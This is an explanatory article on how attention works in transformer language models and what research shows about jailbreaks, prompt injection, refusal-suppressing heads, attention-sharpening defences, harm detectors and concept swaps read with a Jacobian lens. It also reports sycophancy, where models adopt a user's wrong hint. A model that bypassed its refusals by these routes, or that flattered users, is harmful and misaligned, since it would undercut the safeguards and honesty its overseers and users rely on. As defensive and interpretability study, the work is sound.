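# Controlling what a language model attends to, as a means of attack and of oversight

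## How a language model distributes attention, and three meanings of focus

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models. At every step the model draws on some parts of its input more than others, which matters for safety. Developers give a model written rules, such as keeping certain data private, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Both safeguards work only if the model draws on the relevant parts of its input at the right step. An attacker who shifts the model's focus may get past them, and a developer who can read that focus or hold it in place may detect or prevent the attack. How useful this control is to either side depends on how closely the model's conclusions follow its focus.

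Nearly all language models now use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is called attention, and much of this subject's vocabulary comes from it.

### From tokens to attention weights

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. The interpretability paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector starts out holding little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer it holds enough for a final calculation to turn it into a prediction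 of the next token.

Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a small network that works on every position separately. Attention runs in many parallel units called attention heads, each with its own learned parameters. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so 672 heads distribute attention again for every token.

Within one head, a single step goes as follows. The head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*. (Later tokens are off limits, since the model must predict them.) The comparison is a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, divided by the square root of their length *d*. The result is the attention score:

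$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, receive weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Finally, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a last learned matrix $W_O$ converts the sum into a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream:

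$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

The weights in each row sum to one. It therefore makes sense to speak of the share of attention that falls on a stretch of text, and this share is the attention mass of that stretch. For a set of tokens *S*, such as the tokens of an instruction, the mass is

$$M_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

Attention mass is measured for one head at one position. A paper that gives a single figure for a whole model has averaged over heads, layers or positions, and the choice of average can change the result.

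### Dilution and bias

Because the shares sum to one, a larger share for some tokens leaves less for the others. If all tokens have equal scores, a 50-token instruction receives 25% of the attention in a 200-token prompt and 1% in a 5,000-token prompt. Its share falls because the extra tokens increase the denominator of the softmax, even if the instruction is unchanged and nothing in the added text contradicts it.

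Real heads spread attention unevenly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically held 80% of a head's attention mass. High scores can thus protect an instruction, but the gap between its scores and those of other tokens must grow as the text gets longer. To keep its 25% in the 5,000-token prompt, the instruction would need scores about 3.5 points above the rest, because its 50 tokens must together hold a third as much weight as the other 4,950 combined. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general rule that the gap must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on any one token shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for a text of *n* tokens.

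Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured this dilution in six guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content. They hid a harmful passage in harmless encyclopedia text and lengthened the whole from about 250 words to about 32,000. The attention mass on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Equal scores would have produced a larger drop, so the heads do give the passage some extra weight, but not enough to keep its share constant.

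Some designers change the softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in a very large collection to the same dispersion. It tests a version of the softmax that multiplies all scores by a factor that rises with the logarithm of the collection's size. Another remedy in the paper is to shortlist documents before applying the softmax. Other formulas give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. However, most of the evidence on attacks and safeguards comes from models with the standard softmax.

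Anyone with access to the scores can also push the other way. Adding a constant *B* to the score of every instruction token multiplies each of their terms in the softmax by $e^B$, as Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) set out in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the instruction's share divided by everything else's share. The addition multiplies these odds by $e^B$, which gives a new mass of

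$$M' = \frac{e^B M}{e^B M + (1 - M)}$$

If an instruction has 10% of the attention, setting *B* = ln 4 (about 1.39) raises its odds from 1:9 to 4:9 and its share to 4/13, or about 31%. The same *B* would raise a 1% share only to about 4%, and a 50% share to 80%. A fixed bias therefore adds little to an instruction's share, in absolute terms, when dilution has already reduced that share to almost nothing.

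Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The formula also means that raising the instruction's share of attention lowers the share left for the rest of the prompt, which falls from 90% to 69% in the example. The rest of the prompt includes the user's question as well as any text from an attacker. Changing attention weights in this way while the model runs, so that chosen text counts for more or less, is called attention steering.

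### Why weight is not influence

A token can have a large attention weight and still have little effect, because the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight before adding the results, and that vector may be very short. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of length 0.05 makes a contribution of length 0.04. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of length 1 contributes 0.1, two and a half times as much.

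Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt for Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and this one carries no information about the prompt. The usual explanation, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, is that softmax forces a head to distribute its full 100% even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the surplus goes to the sink.

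Barbero and colleagues examined one head in Google's Gemma 7B that shows how this works. The head responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector of the tokens they plotted, and the apostrophe has the longest, so attending to the marker has almost no effect. It also seems useful. When they removed the marker and changed one word of the prompt, the change disturbed the model's vectors at other positions much more than it did with the marker in place.

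Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had found the same pattern in BERT, an earlier model. Separator tokens received very large weights but contributed little once the weights were multiplied by the transformed values. For separators, weight and vector length correlated at −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Raw weights are therefore most misleading for markers and punctuation, and more reliable for comparing two ordinary passages.

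Sinks also make figures for attention mass harder to interpret. *FocuSFT* (2026), which proposes a training method for long texts, found that a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context. In such a model, an instruction that receives 3% of the total attention may receive more than a fifth of the useful attention.

Attention to a passage is also spread unevenly across heads. In the guardrails that Chen and colleagues studied, the top 5% of heads held between 28% and 52% of all attention to the harmful passage. They then increased the attention to the passage in a small set of heads that reliably singled it out. Doubling it raised the share of harmful passages caught by 1.5 percentage points, and multiplying it by eight raised the share by 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of random heads had almost no effect, lowering the share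 very slightly. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), an early work on attention steering, also found that steering every head worked worse than steering selected ones. But Guardieiro and colleagues got good results by applying their bias to every head, so the need for selection seems to depend on the method.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. Many language systems were still recurrent networks, which process words one after another, with an attention step on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that weights which explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it, and that substituting very different weights should change the prediction. The recurrent networks met neither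 condition consistently. For one negative film review, the original weights pointed to "waste" as the deciding word, but Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that pointed to "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures, but objected to the substitution test. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text separately, which leaves so much freedom that finding substitutes is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not rule out the first, since attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

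Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that, on two news datasets, a network with its attention frozen at equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention, so they could not use those datasets to test whether learned weights are informative. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and found that the weights held information about which words mattered. When recognising diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the learned weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from an adversarially trained network.

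Work on transformers has since shifted the debate from how attention weights look to what happens when someone intervenes. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced individual tokens in prompts for four models of up to about 4 billion parameters and recorded how much the answer's score changed. They compared these effects with several methods of estimating influence from the attention weights. Their own method treats the layers as an electrical network in which a strong weight is an easy connection. It scores each token by its easiest route to the answer, and one weak connection is enough to give a route a low score. The token scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is better than it seems, because the effects of two different random replacements of the same token agreed only at 0.59 to 0.71.

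Older methods that add up all possible routes did badly. One of them, attention flow, ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models. Early tokens have far more routes to the answer than late ones, and the sum reflects the number of routes.

Dangal and Shakya (2026) are more sceptical in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a bias towards function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation) in every head of four small models. Attention to those words rose by 16% to 24% over short distances, the only ones they checked. Predictions did not improve. Two models showed no effect, one showed signs of harm, and one showed a mixed effect that came to about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of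 the attention they receive.

Jin and colleagues show that attention weights, traced along the right route, predict which tokens an answer depends on. This is compatible with Dangal and Shakya's finding that more attention mass does not automatically change behaviour. However, Dangal and Shakya boosted attention to commas and prepositions, which are poor substitutes for an instruction, so their experiment leaves open what happens when the boosted text has definite content.

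### Three meanings of focus

So far, "focus" has meant attention weights, that is, which tokens the heads draw on. Writers on AI safety also use the word, or similar words, for two other things.

One is the set of concepts active inside the model. These need not appear in the input or the output. *Verbalizable Representations* introduces a tool for reading them, the Jacobian lens. It starts from a simple question: if one nudges the residual stream at some layer, how does the final layer change, at this position and at later ones? To a first approximation a matrix answers this, the Jacobian. The lens averages that matrix over a thousand prompts, which removes the peculiarities of any single prompt:

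$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position *t*. Multiplying a residual-stream vector by this matrix and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the lens as finding, for each word, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once, and the J-space is the set of states that a small number of them can combine to form. It is roughly the small set of concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

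In an example from the same paper, the lens readings differed from the model's text. When prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out the count, while the lens listed "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top, along with "halfway" and "done". The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

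The remaining meaning of focus is what a model's written reasoning is about. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may discuss the user's request, a safety rule, or an irrelevant puzzle. The steps can also influence the answer, since every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore treats both prompt tokens and generated tokens as points in one network of influence. To test whether a particular step matters, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights on that step to zero and rescales the others. If the step held 20% of a head's attention, the remaining weights each grow by a quarter. The method is approximate because later steps may already contain information from the removed step.

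All three meanings raise the question of whether controlling the focus also controls the conclusion. For attention weights, the question is whether raising an instruction's share of attention makes a model obey it, and lowering that share makes the model break it. For active concepts, it is whether replacing one concept with another changes the answer to match. For written reasoning, it is whether changing what the steps discuss changes the final decision, or whether the model would have reached that decision anyway. A positive answer for one does not imply a positive answer for the others, since a model may attend to a rule without having the concept of harm active, or mention the rule in its reasoning and act against it.

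### Attacks, detectors and who can act where

A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. It competes with the user's instruction, and the user is often the victim.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state to push the model towards a concept or behaviour. Researchers commonly obtain the vector by running the model on examples with and without the behaviour and taking the average difference between the internal states. Unlike attention steering, this method doesn't change the attention weights directly, but changing the internal state can alter them.

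A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether the input is an attack. The standard measure for probes and other detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC does not set the score at which the detector raises an alarm, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if attacks are rare.

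An outsider, such as a user or someone who writes a web page, can influence the model only through text. Text affects the scores because the queries and keys are computed from it, and adding text adds tokens that compete for weight in the softmax. But an outsider cannot choose a value for *B* or add a vector to the residual stream. An operator who runs the model on its own machines can do both, and can also read the model's internal state as it runs. With open-weight models, anyone who downloads the files becomes an operator in this sense, including people who want to remove the safeguards.

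Many companies build products on a closed model that another firm hosts, so they can write its instructions but cannot inspect its internal workings. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, works around this by feeding the same text and the agent's action to a separate model and reading that model's attention weights. Because the weights come from a different model, they are only indirect evidence of what the closed model drew on.

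Many studies of focus edit attention weights or internal concepts directly, so they measure what an operator with access to the model's internals could achieve. It would take separate evidence to show that an outsider could produce the same internal change with words alone.

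## Measurements of attention when safeguards fail

If jailbreaks work by competing for attention, a harmful request should receive less attention when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses. Measurements on open models confirm that attack text draws attention away from the request. Showing that this loss makes the model comply is harder, because attack text also changes much else inside the model.

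### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, compared the attention mass on a harmful request with and without attack text around it. They took the mass at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. For head *h* in layer $\ell$, and a request made up of the tokens *S*, they define the attention rate as

$$\text{AR}^{h,\ell} = \frac{M^{h,\ell}(S)\ \text{with attack text}}{M^{h,\ell}(S)\ \text{without attack text}}$$

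A rate of 1 means the attack text left the request's share unchanged, and a rate of 0.5 means the text halved that share.

Hu and colleagues ran an automated attack, which improves its added text over many rounds, with 100 harmful requests on four small open models: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The attention rate fell in all four. In Gemma 2 9B, the median across all layers and heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. They call this fall attention slipping.

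The added text stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 can't be dilution by extra length. The content of those tokens must have changed the scores. If all other scores stayed the same, the softmax formula implies that the combined weight of the added tokens, relative to the rest of the prompt, would have to grow about ninefold. Raising each of their scores by about 2.2 would have the same effect.

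The attention rate does not show how much attention a head originally gave the request. A drop from 40% to 12% and a drop from 0.4% to 0.12% both give a rate of 0.3. The median also counts every head equally, so it shows little about the few heads that may hold much of the attention to a harmful passage, as in the guardrails Chen and colleagues studied.

For other kinds of attack, Hu and colleagues could not easily follow an attack as it went from failing to succeeding, so they took finished attacks and replaced all, half, a quarter, an eighth or none of the text with a placeholder, choosing the masked parts at random. The less they masked, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate fell. The pattern appeared in all three kinds of attack they tried.

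This makes it unlikely that attention slipping is specific to one attack, but it does not show whether the change in attention causes the attack to succeed. Restoring the attack text restores its effect on attention, along with any other effects it has on the model, such as making compliance look like the natural continuation. The attention rate and the attack's success would then change together even if neither caused the other.

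### Sharpening attention as a defence

If lost attention causes the failure, restoring it should make the model refuse again. Hu and colleagues first looked for this effect in two older defences. Token Highlighter, which they had developed earlier, shrinks the vectors of the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. As Hu and colleagues strengthened either defence, attacks succeeded less often and attention rates rose again. But both defences alter the prompt, so they could weaken an attack for reasons unrelated to attention.

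Their own defence, attention sharpening, leaves the prompt alone and changes the softmax. It divides every attention score by a temperature *T* below 1, which widens the gaps between scores:

$$\alpha'_{ij} \propto e^{s_{ij}/T}$$

It then rescales the weights so that the prompt keeps the same total share of attention relative to the words the model has already written. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring token's share rises from 67% at *T* = 1 to about 87% at *T* = 0.5 and over 99% at *T* = 0.2.

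Sharpening favours the tokens that already receive the most attention, whether or not they are harmful. Hu and colleagues offer two explanations of why it might work. If the request already receives the most attention, sharpening returns more attention to it and the model refuses. If the attack text does, sharpening draws even more attention away from the request, and the model may misunderstand it and fail to give a useful harmful answer. The defence thus corrects the loss of attention in the first explanation but worsens it in the second. A lower rate of successful attacks fits both, so it doesn't confirm that lost attention caused the safeguards to fail.

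Hu and colleagues tested the defence on attack prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without any defence is 100% by construction. They measured answer quality as the share of 805 ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Answers preferred |
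|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening did slightly worse than Token Highlighter on both measures, but it adds no computation, whereas Token Highlighter needs an extra backward pass through the model and SmoothLLM ran 20 copies of each prompt. Hu and colleagues tried to set the older defences to match sharpening on attack success, but SmoothLLM stopped more attacks even at the weakest setting they tried. Its answer quality was therefore poor partly because its defence was stronger. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. With sharpening, 28% of the attacks still succeeded on Gemma 2 9B and 75% on Mistral 7B.

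An attacker who knows about a defence can design attacks against it. When Hu and colleagues ran the automated attack directly on sharpened models, it succeeded 34% of the time at *T* = 0.4 and 23% at *T* = 0.2, compared with 42% on the unmodified models. Most of the improvement came from models that were easy to attack. At *T* = 0.2, the success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering the temperature also made the models' answers to ordinary prompts worse.

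### Attention when an attack fails

Failed attacks offer a better test of whether attention decides an attack's outcome. If it does, attack text should draw less attention away from the request when the model refuses than when it complies. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, expected this result but did not find it.

One study combined 200 harmful requests with four kinds of attack text, and with harmless framing text as a control. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for each model kept only the requests that the model refused without any added text. This left 198 requests for Qwen, 130 for Llama and 32 for Mistral. The attack text drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Several other measures, including how evenly heads spread their attention and how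 much of it went to sinks, also did not distinguish the two outcomes.

This measurement differs from the earlier one. Gautam and colleagues measured where the request's own tokens direct their attention, while Hu and colleagues measured how much attention the last token of the prompt directs to the request. Compliance and refusal could therefore differ in Hu's measure but not in Gautam's. Averaging over many heads could also hide a few that matter. Still, the result rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which an attack succeeds whenever its text attracts enough attention.

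In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues ran a single attack prompt 100 times on each model, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, so that it sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Because the prompt never changed, the model's attention to the request just before it wrote its first word was identical in every run. This attention therefore cannot explain why one run ended in compliance and another in refusal, although it could still affect how likely each outcome was.

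Probes predicted the outcome from the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The signal was weaker in Mistral 7B, but its runs were too lopsided for a fair test. Gautam and colleagues took these readings at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the answer. By then the model may already have started writing a refusal, so part of what the probes detect may be the answer itself rather than an earlier decision.

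Adding a bias to the attention scores of selected heads, or scaling the heads' outputs up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. Removing the outputs altogether reduced compliance with new attack prompts much more, and left responses to harmless prompts close to normal. Some heads therefore help cause jailbreaks, but removing a head removes everything it contributes, including the content of its value vectors. The experiment does not show that the effect comes from how the heads distribute attention.

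Path patching, a more precise method of finding such heads, has the same limitation. As *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes it, researchers run a model on a plain harmful request, which it refuses, and on a jailbreak, which succeeds. They then rerun the plain request with one head's output copied from the jailbreak run and everything else unchanged. If the model's predictions change a lot, that head lies on a causal path to the failure. But the copied output combines attention weights with values, and separating their effects would take a further experiment.

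Gautam and colleagues also trained models to keep their attention constant, by penalising differences between each head's attention on a plain prompt and its attention on the same prompt inside other text. If shifts in attention cause jailbreaks, this training should make jailbreaks less common. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell in four of the five models. It fell from 51% to 23% on Gemma 3 4B, from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B, and slightly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before the training, it rose from 6% to 27%, and it rose by a similar amount on two other sets of requests.

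The same method worked more consistently on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. Before training on attention, a hint at a wrong answer made the five models choose that answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. Afterward, the difference was below one point in every model. But on another sycophancy test, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the models still scored between 79% and 90%.

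The training changes the model's weights, so its benefits may not come from attention alone. On the sycophancy task, training Gemma 3 4B to keep its residual stream constant, instead of its attention, produced similar internal changes and similar results. Stable attention may be one sign that a model has learned to ignore the surrounding text.

### Emphasis in ordinary text

Text that is not an attack can also shift attention. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the letter case of the text in question-answering tests. In Qwen2.5 7B, writing the target passage in capitals raised its attention mass by about 2 percentage points, and alternating upper and lower case raised it by about 2.8 points. Both changes raised attention mass in all seven text models that answer without reasoning first.

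The type style that drew the most attention to the target passage produced the lowest accuracy. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the target 1.7% of its attention in normal type, 2.2% in capitals and 2.7% in alternating case. Its accuracy was 30% with normal type, 44% with capitals and 21% with alternating case. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that alternating case makes the words harder to interpret, and it did move the model's internal vectors further from their normal values than capitals did.

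The gain from capitals is less impressive than it looks because the capitalized passage was the correct answer. A model can pick the one option in capitals because it stands out, without understanding the question any better. The study therefore shows that emphasis can influence a choice when it points to the right answer, but an ordinary user would not know that answer in advance.

Part of the change in attention also comes from how models split text into tokens. Llama 3 encodes "running" as one token and "RUNNING" as two, and two tokens can receive more attention than one. Dillitzer and colleagues checked this on short sentences whose tokenisation stayed stable when the case changed. In these sentences, capitals raised attention by only 0.54 points, while alternating case still raised it by 2.35. By this measure, ordinary capitals are a weak means of control, though people commonly use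 them to stress an instruction.

The study also reports that letter case barely affects models that reason before answering, and suggests that the reasoning filters out its effect. The evidence for this is poor. Of the two text models, gpt-oss-20B answered fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly even in normal type, and the other answered fewer than 7%. Random guessing would do better, so the test probably failed to record their answers properly. Dillitzer and colleagues also measured attention before the models had written any reasoning, so reasoning cannot have reduced the shifts they measured.

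### Suppressed and persistent heads

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether that information pushes the model towards refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured this push in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They started from an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal state largely captures refusal. Researchers compute this direction, like a steering vector, from the average difference between the model's states on harmful and harmless instructions. The further the state lies along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

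Yin and colleagues then traced the direction back through the layers to find out how much each head adds to it. In the notation of the attention formula, a head's contribution at the end of the instruction, position *i*, is

$$s = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot r$$

where *r* is the refusal direction as traced back to that head's layer. A head can therefore attend strongly to a harmful word and still add nothing to the refusal signal.

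Yin and colleagues compared each attention head's contributions on three sets of inputs: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same requests inside attacks that succeeded. The main analysis covered Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, up to the middle layer where the refusal direction is clearest. They counted a head as relevant to safety if its scores for harmful and harmless inputs overlapped by less than half, then checked whether that head's scores changed under attack.

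Most of the relevant attention heads changed little. In Llama 3 8B, 80 of the 416 heads examined distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and responded in much the same way under attack. Another 21 contributed much less to refusal when the attack succeeded, and 17 contributed more. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding counts were 43, 20 and 19 out of 480. The heads that contributed less were mostly in early layers, and those that contributed more were in middle layers.

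These counts depend on the threshold for calling a head suppressed. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama 3 8B has 7 suppressed heads, and with 0.6 it has 45. The samples are also small and unusual, because Yin and colleagues used only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered under attack. They generated about 10,000 attack prompts for each model, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B. They also found a similar division of heads in a supplementary analysis of Llama 3 70B, but from only 40 pairs. Because the samples include no failed attacks, they cannot show whether failed attacks suppress the same heads.

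To test for causation, Yin and colleagues suppressed a few of the vulnerable heads while the models processed plain harmful requests. The models largely stopped refusing, while suppressing random heads had much less effect. Weakening the vulnerable heads is therefore enough to cause the failure, although Yin and colleagues do not conclude that every real attack works this way. The intervention changed what the heads contributed to refusal without changing their attention weights, and it required access to the model's internals.

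### Lost attention or ignored harm

The two sets of measurements suggest different explanations of jailbreaks. One is that the model stops attending to the harmful request, so little triggers a refusal. If so, restoring attention to the request is the more promising defence. The other is that the model still detects the harm but does not act on it, which favours an external monitor that reads this signal and stops the model.

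The persistent signal is strong evidence against a pure version of the first description, but it is weaker under attack than on a plain request. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of head activity along the refusal direction in the later middle layers. Under attack, it was 44% lower than on the plain request in Llama 2 7B and 28% lower in Llama 3 8B. When they also suppressed the heads that respond more strongly under attack (19 in Llama 2 and 17 in Llama 3), it fell by a further 18% and 14%, respectively. These heads therefore supply part of the remaining signal, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

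A breakdown by token also complicates the second description. Yin and colleagues divided each head's contribution into a part from the harmful request and a part from the attack text around it. The request contributed little in either the suppressed or the strengthened heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The attack text lowered the refusal signal by about 1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and raised it by about the same amount in the strengthened ones.

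Yin and colleagues interpret the persistent activity as a representation of the request's harmful meaning. In the strengthened heads, at least, it may partly be a response to the attack text itself, which often has features that the model associates with harmful prompts. That part of the activity would still be useful for detection, but it would only show that the model detects suspicious text. The 80 stable heads in Llama 3 8B are better evidence that the model represents the harmful meaning, because they respond to harmful requests with or without an attack.

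The descriptions are also partly compatible. An attention rate of 0.3 means the request keeps almost a third of its former share of attention in the median head, which may be enough for some heads to register it. Attack text could reduce attention to the request and, separately, push the early heads away from refusal. To learn how much each effect matters, researchers would need to measure both in the same prompts, including failed attacks, and then restore one without the other. The interventions by Gautam and colleagues come closest to this, and suggest that changing attention alone has only a modest effect.

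### A detector built on the persistent signal

If a model's internal activity signals harm even when the model complies, an operator should be able to detect that signal before the model answers. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's internal components at the end of the prompt, scores each one against its usual activity on harmless text, and averages the highest scores. It classifies the prompt as harmful if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector doesn't require training the model, but it does require access to the model's internals and labelled examples to determine its settings.

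For Llama 3 8B, the method averages the top 875 of 1,055 components that separate harmful from harmless inputs, so it does not rely only on the persistent heads. Its success supports the general point that information about harm survives in the model, but it does not test the small groups of heads.

Yin and colleagues tested the detector, which reads a model's internal state, on ten datasets. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. On Llama 3 8B the detector averaged 0.89, about the same as WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, at 0.88. Using the model's own refusals as a detector gave 0.80. The gap between the detector and refusals was much larger in models that refuse less reliably. On one collection of attacks, Gemma 2B's refusals scored 0.27 and the detector scored 0.98. On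 Llama 2 7B, one of the two models used in the analysis of attention heads, the detector averaged only 0.75.

False alarms are a serious weakness. Of about a thousand harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the detector for Llama 3 8B correctly passed only 42%. The model itself accepted 33%, and two other detectors that need no training passed 29% and 5%. An operator who blocked every prompt the detector flagged would turn away more than half of these legitimate requests.

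## Experiments that replace the concepts a model is working with

The refusal direction that Yin and colleagues traced measures only how strongly a model's internal state favours refusal. The Jacobian lens lists, as words, the concepts the model is working with, and lets researchers replace one with another. If the answer changes to match the new concept, the model was probably relying on the old one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made hundreds of these replacements, mostly in Anthropic's Claude models. The answer often changed to match the new concept on questions that require a reasoning step the model doesn't write out, but on some other tasks the replacement had no effect.

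### Reading and swapping concepts

To read a residual-stream vector $h_\ell$, researchers multiply it by the averaged Jacobian $J_\ell$, rescale the result and apply the model's own final matrix $W_U$, which turns a vector into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

Each token also has its own direction in the residual stream, one row of $W_U J_\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call its lens vector. Pushing the state along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and the J-space they form accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states. Shortly before the last layer, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

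To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each lens vector the state contains. Call these amounts $c_s$ for the original concept and $c_t$ for its replacement. They then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t$$

If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". The researchers usually made the same swap at every token position and in many layers.

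In one early test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced this with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, argues that if the J-space only recorded a decision made elsewhere in the network, as a scoreboard records a game, the edit would have changed nothing. However, the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that they affect a word the model is about to say. Replacing a concept that the model uses but never says is a harder test.

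### Changing a silent step

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replace the concept "spider" with "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6. They never supplied the number 6, so the model must have derived it from "ant".

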